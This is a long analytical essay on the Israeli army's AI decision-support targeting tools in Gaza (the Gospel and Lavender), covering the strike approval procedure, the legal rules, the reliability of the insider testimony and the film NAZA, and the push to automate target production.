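# Who set the thresholds for Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

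## How is an Israeli strike supposed to be approved, and what do the Gospel and Lavender do?

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, led an attack on southern Israel in which nearly 1,200 people died, most of them civilians. The attackers took more than 250 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza, home to roughly two million people, the same day and sent in ground forces later that month. It aimed to dismantle Hamas as both an army and a government.

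During the war, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two data systems to help find targets to bomb. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects. Lavender deals with people. Insiders say it rates Gaza's residents by how likely they are to be militants, while the IDF calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Both are decision-support systems, which means they sort data and make suggestions to people who formally make the decision. Human Rights Watch (2024) considers the tools dangerous and their use possibly unlawful, but agrees that they are not autonomous weapons and that a human decides on each attack.

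So the argument is about the people and the rules they worked under. A suggested target must pass several thresholds before it is bombed. These are numbers or rules, set before anyone considers an individual strike, that determine whether a person or building may be targeted and whether a strike may go ahead. The official procedure shows which offices were in a position to set them.

### The offices

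The Intelligence Directorate gathers and interprets information and writes the rules for making an object or a person a target. Its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, intercepts communications and houses a Data Science and AI Center. According to insider testimony that *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott 2024) compares with the army's version, Unit 8200 also chose the criteria Lavender used to sort people. A separate targeting directorate employs hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build a "bank" of targets before a war starts, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI* from RUSI, a defence think tank in London. Southern Command, the regional headquarters, ran the war in Gaza, and the air force carries out the air strikes.

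The lawyers belong to the Military Advocate General's Corps. Its international law department examines proposed targets, and reservists and other specialists join the department in wartime. A statement of Israel's legal position on its operation against Iran, printed in the law journal *JUSTICE*, describes the department as independent of the chain of command. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American law blog, stresses this independence, arguing that lawyers who report only to other lawyers do not have to please a commander who finds the rules too strict.

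### The law

Three rules govern the choice of targets. *Distinction* means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. This is judged by what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not by the actual result. *Precaution* requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance through the choice of weapon, the timing or a warning.

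Israel has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules, but it accepts nearly all of them as binding custom. Articles of War's *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023), by the US Army lawyer John Merriam, finds Israel's positions well within the mainstream. Israel holds that membership in the armed wing of Hamas is enough to make a man a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross would limit this to members with a continuous combat function, a limit that the United States also rejects. On Israel's reading, the newest recruit is as lawful a target as a brigade commander, and either may be attacked at home if the other two rules are satisfied. In case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, but the army asks only whether a reasonable commander, with the information and time available, would still have been in doubt.

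None of the three rules says in numbers how sure an officer must be or how many civilian deaths are excessive. An army that wants many officers to decide quickly and consistently will be tempted to set those numbers itself, but they are then military orders, not law. The Cipher Brief argues in the army's defence that a strike below an authorized number of civilian deaths may still be disproportionate, and one above it may be lawful. That is correct, but it also means that staying within the number does not show whether a strike was lawful.

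### The army's two texts

The IDF has set out its side mainly in two documents. Its April 2024 reply to the *Guardian*, the British newspaper that had carried the insiders' account of Lavender, is short and consists largely of denials. A web page of 18 June 2024, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, describes the procedure and both systems at length (IDF, 2024).

The June page now gives 19 October 2026 as the date of its last update but doesn't list the changes. The update came eighteen days after the army's public reply to *NAZA*, a documentary in which insiders describe the targeting. The core of the page is certainly older. *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), by Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, summarized the army's explanation ten days after the page first appeared. That summary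 already includes the written procedure, the second officer and the insistence that a suggestion from the Gospel is never sufficient on its own. When the IDF (2025) answered the *New York Times* in January 2025, it also reused the page's wording about tools that help analysts cross-reference existing sources. The questions and answers at the end are the most likely addition. The body of the page denies that the tools "autonomously" select targets, while the questions and answers use "independently", the word in the army's reply to the film. This is a guess based on vocabulary, and the description of the procedure doesn't depend on it.

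### One target, from analyst to bomb

When the Gospel suggests a target, such as a house in Gaza City, an intelligence analyst must examine the grounds for the suggestion, check any other relevant information, and decide whether the house meets the definition of a military objective. It does if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. A house qualifies by use if fighters store rockets there, and may qualify by purpose if they are about to occupy it. If the suggested target is a man, the analyst must establish that he belongs to an organized armed group or takes a direct part in the fighting. These steps are set out in a standard operating procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, which binds every intelligence officer in the army.

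The analyst's finding then goes to an authorized intelligence officer for approval. An Israeli intelligence official also told the *Washington Post*, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted, that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation from the army's "big data processing" systems. The army has not published the procedure, so it is harder to establish what the officer must look at before signing. Schmitt supposes, from American practice, that the procedure sometimes requires several independent sources and sets special conditions for sensitive sites, but presents this as an informed guess.

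This approval makes the house a target, but nobody has yet decided to bomb it. It passes to a planning cell of operations staff, intelligence analysts and legal advisers, who consider whether the target is worth attacking, with what weapon, when, and with how much harm to people nearby. The army calls this harm NAZA, from the Hebrew for collateral damage, and in practice the term means the number of civilians whom planners expect a strike to kill. The estimate depends on the weapon as well as the neighbourhood. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* gives an example from the intelligence specialist Matías Rott, in which a bomb that strikes one side of a building may catch the house next door in its blast, while a bomb from the opposite direction directs its blast onto open ground. Planners can also delay the fuse so that the bomb explodes below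 the surface, or wait for an hour when fewer people are about.

Even people who defend the army disagree about how thoroughly its lawyers examine each target. The Volokh Conspiracy says they vet every one, except when troops under fire need immediate air support, and Merriam also writes that lawyers review each target that planners propose. Elliott doubts that they could have done so in October 2023. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first hundred hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the process, accepts 50 as a close estimate of the most lawyers Southern Command could have had on rotation. Elliott reckons from this that perhaps ten were checking targets at any one time, which gives each of them about seventeen minutes per target, around the clock. That is ample for a rocket launcher in a field but very little for a block of flats.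 Elliott concedes that some of the targets had passed review before the war, but an earlier approval would not show who was in the building at the time of the strike.

Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath Elliott's article that legal review of every file is good practice when there is time, but that an army in large-scale combat does not always have time. This may well be true of war, but it is an awkward defence of the Israeli procedure because it gives up the safeguard that other defenders put first.

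Under army procedure, an operational commander makes the final decision on whether to strike, weighing the military case together with policy, legal and humanitarian considerations. The commander therefore has *formal authority*, the power to decide that written procedure gives to an office. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the army's shortest account of the process, in which authorized intelligence officers identify targets, "relevant professionals" plan the strikes and operational commanders decide. The army adds that intelligence staff see only the early stages, and uses this against the insiders, most of whom come from intelligence.

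The rank of the commander who must approve a strike varies. The army told the *New York Times* that its regulations may move decisions between levels of command and may require higher approval when the estimate of civilian harm passes certain thresholds. It did not give the thresholds. For a target close to a hospital, school or mosque, the senior commander in the area must consent, and sometimes the chief of staff, according to The Algemeiner's *The IDF's Meticulous Targeting of Hamas in Gaza* (2023). The same article, which is favourable to the army, says the process normally takes between a few minutes and an hour, and that the pilot must finally see the target and verify independently that no civilians are in the area. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the air force has diverted missiles in flight when civilians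 appeared. But a pilot cannot see who is asleep inside an apartment building, so strikes on homes have to rely mostly on the estimate made on the ground.

This is a respectable procedure, and much of it resembles what other Western armies do. The public evidence for it comes mostly from the army. Merriam and Schmitt studied Israeli targeting at the army's invitation in 2015, and each says he has no inside knowledge of how it conducted strikes in this war. The rules also changed during the war. The January 2025 statement says that the Hamas attack required an immediate adjustment of operational regulations, and that adjustments continued as the war went on. The April 2024 reply maintains that the army's legal policy on who may be attacked "did not change during the course of the war". The two statements are compatible, because the army can change its orders, which contain the thresholds, without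 changing its legal policy.

### What the systems do, according to the army

According to the army, the Gospel combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests to analysts which physical objects are more likely than others to have a military connection. Analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorized the underlying material, which may include satellite images, intercepted calls, informants' reports and captured documents. The army first used the system operationally in 2021, during an earlier round of fighting in Gaza. According to Schmitt, the Gospel does not estimate civilian harm, and analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind a suggestion and assess it themselves.

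The army's June page describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organizes and connects existing information about operatives of armed groups in Gaza. In an example from Schmitt, analysts have an intercepted call about a coming rocket attack, from the phone of a man they suspect of belonging to Hamas. They query Lavender and it returns the data the army holds on him, but they still have to determine his status. The army says in both texts that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and adds in the June page that a man's presence in the database cannot by itself identify him as a target. When the *New York Times* reported that some units had treated a listing as confirmation, the army answered that it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols.

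In its April reply, the army goes further and denies having any AI that picks out operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is a claim about the software itself. The army's other statements about Lavender concern the rules for its use, and they could all be true even if Lavender rates people.

### What the systems do, according to the insiders

In April 2024, *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, reported the accounts of six intelligence officers. They said Lavender uses surveillance data on Gaza's population to rate how likely each person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. People above a certain rating became candidates for attack, some 37,000 of them at one stage. The Gospel produced lists of buildings to target. Human Rights Watch,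 drawing on press reports, says its lists included military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", large civilian structures that the army reportedly attacked for the shock their destruction would cause.

The insiders also describe a third tool, Where's Daddy?, which neither of the army's two texts mentions. It follows mobile phones and alerts operators when a marked man enters a particular place, often his family's house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with this function but did not confirm further technical details. An officer whom +972 Magazine identifies only as A. said that the army bombed operatives at home "without hesitation, as a first option", and that the system "is built to look for them in these situations".

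Elliott thinks the two accounts can largely be reconciled, because the army describes what it designed the tools to do and the insiders describe what officers did with them under pressure in the autumn of 2023. This explanation works well enough for the Gospel, since a suggestion and a recommendation are nearly the same thing and the dispute is over how closely anyone examined them. It works less well for Lavender, because the accounts disagree about whether the software estimates if a man is a militant.

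In February 2023, before the war, the head of data science and AI at the army's Unit 8200 gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or a closely related system. Its method, positive-unlabeled learning, starts from a set of people whom the army already suspects (the positives) and a much larger population about whom it has reached no conclusion (the unlabeled). An algorithm identifies the characteristics that distinguish the first group, then scores each person in the second by how closely they match. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, suggests that these characteristics might include membership of a chat group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone or address, though many people change both during a war.

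This is hard to reconcile with the April denial, unless the tool in the presentation was unrelated to Lavender or "predict" has a special meaning. Schmitt gives the word one such meaning when he writes that Lavender does not anticipate who *might become* a member of an armed group. Nobody had claimed that it did. The insiders' claim is about whether a man is a militant now, and a score for his resemblance to known militants is a prediction in the ordinary statistical sense. The insiders' account is better supported on this question, although the link between the presentation and Lavender remains an inference.

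It is unclear whether people or an algorithm chose the traits used to identify Hamas members. Elliott pictures people at Unit 8200 listing a Hamas member's attributes and then looking for men who fit. In the method that Human Rights Watch describes, the algorithm derives the criteria from examples. People would then have chosen the examples and the score that counted as high enough, but not the traits that put a particular man above it.

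### The thresholds

The law and the procedure, as the army describes them, leave at least six matters for someone to settle before the first strike.

1. How many targets the army needed, and how fast. The law sets no ceiling, and the army itself points out that it limits neither the number nor the pace of lawful strikes.
2. What rating made a person a militant. The *rating cut-off* appears in neither of the army's two texts, which do not acknowledge a rating at all. Human Rights Watch cites reports that officers were responsible for setting it.
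3. How much checking a suggestion required. The June page demands that an analyst "thoroughly" explore a suggestion from the Gospel, without naming a minimum of time or of sources. Insiders speak of 20 seconds for a man whom Lavender had marked. The name for this human check, before a target goes forward for approval, is *review*.
4. Which ranks the army could attack at home. The question is sharpest for the *junior operative*, a low-ranking member, or suspected member, of one of the armed wings, whose death brings little military advantage to set against the deaths of a family.
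5. How many civilians a strike could kill. A *civilian limit* is the greatest number of expected civilian deaths that the army allowed for a class of strike. The army denies that any such number ever gave automatic approval, and says that each strike needs its own assessment.
6. What proof the army needed that the target was there. A phone can enter a house in someone else's pocket, and its owner can leave again before the aircraft arrives.

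## Where does the evidence come from, and how far can it be trusted?

The army has not published the value of any of these thresholds. Most of what the public knows about them comes from soldiers who talked to journalists anonymously, and many of those soldiers talked to the same journalist. A claim that has appeared in a magazine, a newspaper and a film may therefore come from only one person.

### The +972 investigations and the Guardian

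Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, wrote both of the investigations that made the systems widely known. +972 Magazine and Local Call published the first on 30 November 2023. He interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including some from military intelligence and the air force, and combined their accounts with Palestinian testimony and the army's public statements. That article dealt mainly with the Gospel and the targeting of buildings. The April 2024 investigation, the source of most claims about Lavender, relied on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had all served in the war and used AI to find targets.

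Six sources is a respectable number for a secret programme, and because they used the tool, they are well placed to describe its use. But not every claim comes from all six. Elliott attributes the figure of 37,000 to four of them, while other details come from a single officer identified by a letter.

The Guardian reported the same six officers' accounts at the same time, because Abraham had shared them with the newspaper before publication. Its editors could judge the testimony for themselves, and they obtained the army's reply, so the article is a second editorial judgement on the same witnesses.

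In *+972 and Local Call*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Abraham describes two kinds of source. Some are whistleblowers who want other Israelis to know what is going on, and others talk freely because they think everything the army does in this war is justified. Officers who approve of the bombing may exaggerate their part in it, but they have no obvious reason to invent a permissive rule. Neither group is a fair sample of the people who did this work, because an analyst who followed the written procedure every day and saw nothing wrong with it had less reason to meet a reporter. The interviews can establish that a practice existed in some units, but they are weak evidence of how common it was.

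+972 Magazine opposes Israel's rule over the Palestinians, and Abraham now describes the killing of civilians in Gaza as premeditated and intentional. But his April article includes facts that favor the army. As The Jerusalem Post points out, one officer told Abraham that after Lavender had marked a man and a person had checked the target, the bombing was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". Some attacks on suspected junior operatives did not go ahead. A reporter who wanted only to incriminate the army would have left this out. Both sides now agree that the army estimated civilian deaths before striking, so the remaining dispute is over how many it accepted.

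### Other reporters, a recorded officer and the army itself

The best independent check is a New York Times investigation published in December 2024. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and read dozens of military records. Abraham's articles mostly lacked such documents and had few sources from the later stages of the process. The IDF replied that the newspaper "misconstrues and misstates" its regulations, above all by implying a sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. Even so, two groups of journalists, each with its own sources, reported the same figure of 20.

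In the same month, The Washington Post used its own sources to describe how Unit 8200 built its tools. It also reported that senior officers had begun arguing before the war about whether the machines' recommendations received enough scrutiny. The article is more useful for understanding how recommendations were checked than for numbers.

Much of the apparent further confirmation is commentary on these reports. Human Rights Watch took most of its account of wartime practice from the press, and Elliott worked from the +972 and Guardian articles and the army's answer to them. Both add analysis, but neither provides new testimony about the rating cut-off. The exception is the phone-tracking tool, which Human Rights Watch confirmed itself. The February 2023 presentation from Unit 8200 is unusually good evidence because an officer explained the method in his own words before there was any scandal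 to respond to. But he spoke eight months before the war, so his account doesn't show what rating the army used in October 2023.

The army holds the orders, strike files and system logs, and it could settle most of these questions by publishing them. It also has the strongest interest in the answers, so its statements are most credible when it admits something awkward, such as that it adjusted its operational regulations immediately after the Hamas attack.

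Ben Kimon reproduces the seven points of the army's formal response to *NAZA*. Three of them state what "binding IDF directives" require or permit, but officers can break a directive or follow a looser, unwritten practice. Other points are flat denials of fact, such as the army's statement that it never planned, approved or carried out a strike in which it expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". That denial is more informative than a statement about directives because one authentic strike file would refute it.

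### The documentary

Abraham and fellow Israeli filmmaker Rachel Szor presented their 80-minute film *NAZA* at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026, and it won the Special Jury Prize. The festival's page, La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), lists the Guardian and JW Films as producers. The newspaper planned to stream the film free on its website from late November, after a run in cinemas.

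Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, at night on Tel Aviv rooftops. Most were intelligence officers, and all feared retaliation if the army identified them. The filmmakers kept the soldiers' faces in darkness and altered their voices. According to Screen Daily, the producer Jim Wilson asked the festival to announce the film late, on 24 August, so the team could finish disguising the soldiers.

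It is hard to learn what these people did in the war. The festival's synopsis says they "designed and operated" the systems. A Reuters report, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), calls them intelligence officers and soldiers involved in the war. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Naza* mentions officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which doesn't appear in the army's targeting procedure. Their roles matter because someone who designed Lavender would know what a rating measured, and perhaps who chose the cut-off, while someone who only operated it might know neither.

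Much of the testimony about targeting was already public. Abraham and Szor say they published some of it almost immediately, in articles for +972, Local Call and the Guardian. The film's 24 witnesses therefore very probably overlap with the seven from 2023 and the six from 2024, and the three groups should not be counted as 37 separate people.

Szor makes a modest claim for what the film adds. Szor told Screen Daily that when newspapers made such allegations, the army's spokesman "just denied it", and that Israelis might find it harder to ignore people speaking Hebrew on camera. That gives the allegations more publicity but adds only a little evidence. The film also introduced a claim that has since dominated the argument, from a witness who says that the army approved a strike in which it expected 500 civilians to die. Other testimony is closer to what earlier sources had described, including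 that of a witness who said "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", as quoted in The National's *Naza review* (2026).

The directors chose not to dwell on their witnesses' motives because they wanted to keep attention on the victims. They write that some of the soldiers spoke out of guilt or shame, and others out of pride in their professional accomplishments. Leaving this out of the film is easy to respect as a moral choice, but it makes the testimony harder to weigh, because guilt and pride are both likely to distort a soldier's memory, in different directions.

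### Do intelligence officers know how the army decides on a strike?

Zlochin (2026) makes the critics' case most fully in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article for the Jewish Chronicle, a British Jewish newspaper. Zlochin argues that intelligence officers do not order strikes, and that the planners, lawyers and commander do their work after the analysts have finished. If an analyst reports sixty people in a building, the planners may then warn the residents to leave, pick a smaller bomb or drop the target, and the analyst may never hear of it. If he later tells a journalist about "a strike with sixty NAZA", he is reporting an estimate that the final plan may have made obsolete.

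Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, which is sympathetic to the filmmakers, explains a NAZA number as the number of civilian deaths that the army deems acceptable. In military usage it is the number expected, and a high one can be the reason for calling a strike off. Abraham has also blurred the line between providing intelligence for a strike and approving it. Zlochin quotes an interview in which he said that intelligence officers can hear babies crying and "still order another strike". The directors' article is more careful, saying that one officer listened to families in hundreds of cases and then "gave the clearance" to bomb them. This may mean that he confirmed the target was at home so that a strike someone else had approved could go ahead, which would still be grave but is different from approving the strike himself.

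The objection therefore has force, but the army has overstated it. On 24 September 2026 a military official told the Israeli news channel i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages, and that all the interviewees served in the first and had no access to the later ones (*IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process*, 2026). Ten days earlier, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), the army had said that nobody could independently verify the service and role of the witness who spoke of 500 deaths. If the army doesn't know who a witness is, it cannot know at which stage that witness worked. In its formal response a week later, the army said more cautiously that the interviewees "usually" refer to the early stages. The army's own description of its procedure also places intelligence analysts in the planning cell, alongside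 operations staff and lawyers.

The Guardian answered the army on 1 October. According to Zlochin, the newspaper denied that everyone in the film was a low-ranking officer who had seen only the first steps of targeting, and said some had worked in operations or in the final authorization of strikes. *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*, a report in the Israeli daily Maariv, adds that the Guardian said it was false to describe all 24 as junior officers and cited classified documents and more than 100 sources.

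If this is right, it answers the objection for part of the testimony. Judging how much would require knowing how many of the 24 took part in final authorization and which claims are theirs. Zlochin replies that the Guardian's own headlines had advertised a film about intelligence officers. That reply is weak, because a headline describing most of a group isn't evidence about the rest. A better reason for caution is that the Guardian produced the film it is vouching for.

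Zlochin also cites a detailed rebuttal by Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who drew on his own experience of strike discussions during the war. Miron signed his name, which is an advantage over the film's witnesses. Ynet's *מרגעי הכאוס ב 7/10 ועד להשבת כל השבויים מעזה* (2026) is about a reserve officer also called Yair Miron, though it gives his rank as major. That officer served in the war room of military intelligence's unit for hostages and missing persons and has written a novel based on that time. He is probably the same man. If so, Miron was an intelligence officer who took part in strike discussions, which supports his right to speak about them but contradicts the argument that intelligence people never see them. His experience may also have been unusual, because the army presumably took more care over strikes that might kill hostages than over most others.

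How much this matters depends on the threshold. Analysts who checked men marked by Lavender know how long they spent on each check, and they know a rating cut-off or a civilian limit if a superior gave it to them as a rule to apply. They are poor witnesses to a commander's reasons for approving a particular strike. Someone may also work with a number for months without learning who chose it, so testimony from low-ranking personnel is better evidence of what the thresholds were than of who set them.

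Senior officers, by contrast, are in a position to know who decided, but they may have to answer for the decision. In *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (Eichner, 2026), Col. A., a fighter pilot and former commander of the Ramat David air base, says that planners assess the risk to civilians at every stage and that the army approved no strike with 500 expected deaths. The colonel's testimony about planning is informed, but the colonel is named only by an initial, and one pilot can hardly vouch for every strike in a long war.

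The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli filmmakers launch counter-documentary to rebut ‘NAZA’* describes an organized attempt to supply such voices. In the 49-minute film, *Naza: The Real Story*, senior commanders and intelligence officers give their own account of the war. Zehavi argues in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage* that *Naza*'s directors wholly misinterpreted the army's efforts to prevent civilian casualties. Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel, helped to develop the method for estimating civilian harm, so she is an expert on it but is also defending her own work. Itai Ofir, the army's chief lawyer, is in a similar position because his corps advises on the strikes. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *‘The film distorts reality’* that Ofir called *Naza*'s allegations disconnected from reality, but also conceded that the army had failed to stop violence by Jewish extremists in the West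 Bank.

### Missing details, editing and the right of reply

The army's other main complaint is that the film contains nothing anyone could check. The army says the directors cite no military directives or records from the time, and that their accounts of strikes lack targets, dates, places and casualty figures (i24NEWS, *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'*, 2026). Without these details the claims can't be checked, which is a serious defect, though there are good reasons for leaving them out. Abraham and Szor say the film is about orders and policies, and a date and an address might well give away the person who supplied them. The Guardian's classified documents may confirm some of the claims, but readers will have to take that on trust until the newspaper publishes the documents.

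HonestReporting, a pro-Israel press-monitoring group, goes further. In *The Real “NAZA”*, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the directors of selective editing and leading questions, and says they misleadingly cut remarks by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog. In her best example, an intelligence operative tells Abraham that his unit worked to thwart Palestinian petitions to the International Criminal Court. Abraham asks whether he knows of cases that complainants withdrew because of operations he took part in, and he replies "Definitely". The directors identify no case, complainant or date. The criticism is fair, because Abraham made the allegation himself and the witness only agreed. The exchange doesn't bear directly on the thresholds, but it gives viewers a reason to ask what questions led to the other answers.

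The directors did not put their allegations to the army before the premiere, and afterwards they declined to give it a copy of the film. The army says it had to base its response on press reports, the directors' statements and an account from a representative who attended a public screening. The witnesses' fear of exposure explains the secrecy, and Israeli ministers have since threatened the directors, which suggests the fear was reasonable. But journalists can put an allegation to an army without revealing who made it, as the Guardian did with the Israeli army in April 2024. The army was also hasty, since it was already rejecting the claim about 500 deaths on 14 September, when, by Columbia Journalism Review's account, its officials had not yet seen the film.

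Cox, the former military lawyer who replied to Elliott in 2024, would treat all reporting from unnamed sources with extreme caution because, he wrote, such people may or may not be unbiased and well informed. His argument is hard to dispute when there is only one witness, but it is weaker when separate reporters hear the same thing from different sources, or when an officer has described the method in public.

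### What the main claims rest on

Counting articles is a poor way to measure support for either side. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, Ben Kimon and i24NEWS all report the same army response of 1 October, and Zlochin's argument about the stages of targeting closely follows that response. The table lists the sources for the claims that matter most for the thresholds.

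| Claim | Witnesses | Documents and statements on the record |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests buildings to analysts | Insiders | The army's own description agrees |
| Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants | Officers in the April 2024 article | The 2023 presentation describes a similar tool; the army denies having AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist |
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people at one stage | Four of the six officers in that article | No public document |
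| A check on a marked man took about 20 seconds | Officers in that article | No public document; Elliott notes that the army did not explicitly deny it |
| A tool signals when a marked man comes home | Officers in that article | Human Rights Watch confirmed the function separately |
| The army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in some classes of strike | Officers in that article, the New York Times's sources and a witness in *NAZA* | The Times also read military records; the army denies any automatic authorization for a fixed number |
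| The army approved a strike with 500 expected civilian deaths | One witness in *NAZA* | No public document; the army denies it outright |

The claim about 500 deaths has the least support of these and has drawn the strongest denials, but the rest of the testimony should be judged separately. Even if the army proved that no such strike took place, the New York Times's interviews and records would still support the figure of 20.

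## Who pressed for machine-made targets, and who decided how many were needed?

The army has been much more open about how many targets it produced than about the rules for choosing them. Its generals discussed target production in interviews before the war, and its spokesman published running totals in the first weeks of the bombing. The number of targets is therefore the best documented of the six thresholds, but the totals show only what the army struck, not who asked for that many targets.

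### Running out of targets

In earlier campaigns, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value in Gaza. In *A mass assassination factory*, +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, intelligence officers who served in those campaigns said that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, this happened after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021.

Targets took a long time to prepare. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a *Washington Post* investigation, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. According to the NZ Herald reprint, Unit 8200 had long kept a bank of exact coordinates for people and infrastructure belonging to Hamas and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. An entry might specify one tunnel or one floor of an apartment building. Analysts had to confirm each entry from independent sources and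 keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. A few weeks of bombing could use up targets that had taken years to prepare.

In 2019 the army created the Targets Administrative Division to produce targets faster. This is the targeting directorate that, according to RUSI, builds the target bank before a war. Aviv Kochavi, the army's chief of staff until January 2023, told the news site Ynet after he retired that the division was a machine that used AI to turn data into targets better and faster than any human could. He said it generated 100 new targets a day during the war of May 2021, whereas "there were times" before then when the army had produced only 50 a year in Gaza.

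Others often repeat this comparison, sometimes without the words "there were times". The *Post* gives 50 a year simply as what analysts could produce before the Gospel. That cannot have been the normal rate. The air force struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014, and although troops may have discovered some during the fighting, analysts would have needed a century to find that many at 50 a year. Kochavi was probably thinking of a quiet period or one demanding kind of target. Production certainly rose, but his two numbers are a poor measure of how much.

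The air force attacked 1,500 targets in the eleven days of the 2021 war, about 136 a day, so its stock of targets was shrinking even at Kochavi's rate of 100 new ones a day. The army first used the Gospel operationally in that war. A commander from Unit 8200 later said in a talk at Tel Aviv University that the army had used data science to hit 450 targets during the war, including a missile squad commander and an anti-tank unit. Those 450 were less than a third of the total, and the air force still ran short of targets.

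The army nevertheless treated 2021 as a triumph. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom Israeli military intelligence briefed that year, told the *Post* that senior commanders only wanted to talk about "the world's first AI war". Early in 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank told the *Jerusalem Post* that the army could now generate targets faster than it attacked them. That may have been true of a short round of fighting, but in the war that began that October the bank soon ran low.

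Inside the division, producing targets seems to have been a goal in itself. A soldier who worked there told +972 Magazine that the staff followed a checklist and had no time to look deeply into a target, because "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This is one person's account and may not fit every team. But people whose superiors count their targets will tend to produce more of them, whether or not a commander elsewhere has asked for more.

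The army later changed how it described its targeting tools. On 2 November 2023 its spokesman promoted the Gospel as a way of using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The following June, the IDF published a page denying that its tools can "select or generate targets on their own". The two statements are compatible if "on their own" means without an analyst's approval, since an analyst still had to accept each suggestion. But +972 Magazine had published both of its investigations between the two statements, and the speed that the army had promoted was now a reason to criticise it.

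### The "human bottleneck"

Yossi Sariel made the fullest case for automating target production. He wrote *The Human-Machine Team* during a 2019 sabbatical at the Pentagon-funded National Defense University in Washington, and published it in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." In 2024 +972 Magazine confirmed that the author was the commander of Unit 8200.

Sariel wanted a machine that could process huge amounts of data during a war and generate thousands of potential targets. He thought people were too slow and called them a "human bottleneck", both in finding targets and in deciding whether to approve them. He also thought that, beyond Gaza, algorithms could predict attacks by lone terrorists from phone locations, drone footage and social media posts, and that within five years they could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialize in foreign languages.

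Sariel left the decision to attack with humans. This is consistent with the complaint about approval, because the army approves a target and orders a strike in separate steps, and he wanted to speed up approval. But if analysts pass on a hundred targets a day instead of ten, the bottleneck moves to the planners, lawyers and commanders who are supposed to check them, and who have a tenth of the time for each target unless the army gives them more staff.

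Sariel's book, written on sabbatical, is weak evidence of what the army did, but he got the chance to carry out his ideas. Kochavi, who was also enthusiastic about AI, chose him in the summer of 2020 to lead Unit 8200. Sariel took command in February 2021, three months before the war in which the army first used the Gospel. He sped up a programme that others had begun. When he took over, the unit had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years, and the targeting division already existed.

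The pressure for machine-made targets therefore came from generals who remembered running out of them. Neither Kochavi's account of how production began nor the *Post*'s mentions a politician.

### The remaking of Unit 8200

Under Sariel the army grouped its intelligence work into what commanders called "AI factories", housed in a new targets centre at the Nevatim air base in southern Israel. Each factory designed hundreds of specialised algorithms. The algorithms' estimates fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query.

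Some of these tools did narrow jobs well. Hamas fighters used a particular kind of fabric to hide the digging when they buried a rocket, and engineers trained an image-recognition program to look for that fabric in thousands of satellite photographs. A former officer told the *Post* that such tools did a week's work in half an hour. An analyst can check such a result by looking at the photograph.

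Intercepted conversations, which were among the Gospel's raw materials, were harder for software to interpret. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and an early system could not distinguish them from people talking about fruit. One internal audit found that some programs for processing Arabic failed to recognize important slang, and two people told the *Post* of an audit that found a language tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. These audits tested language software, not the Gospel's suggestions as a whole, so they don't give an error rate for targets.

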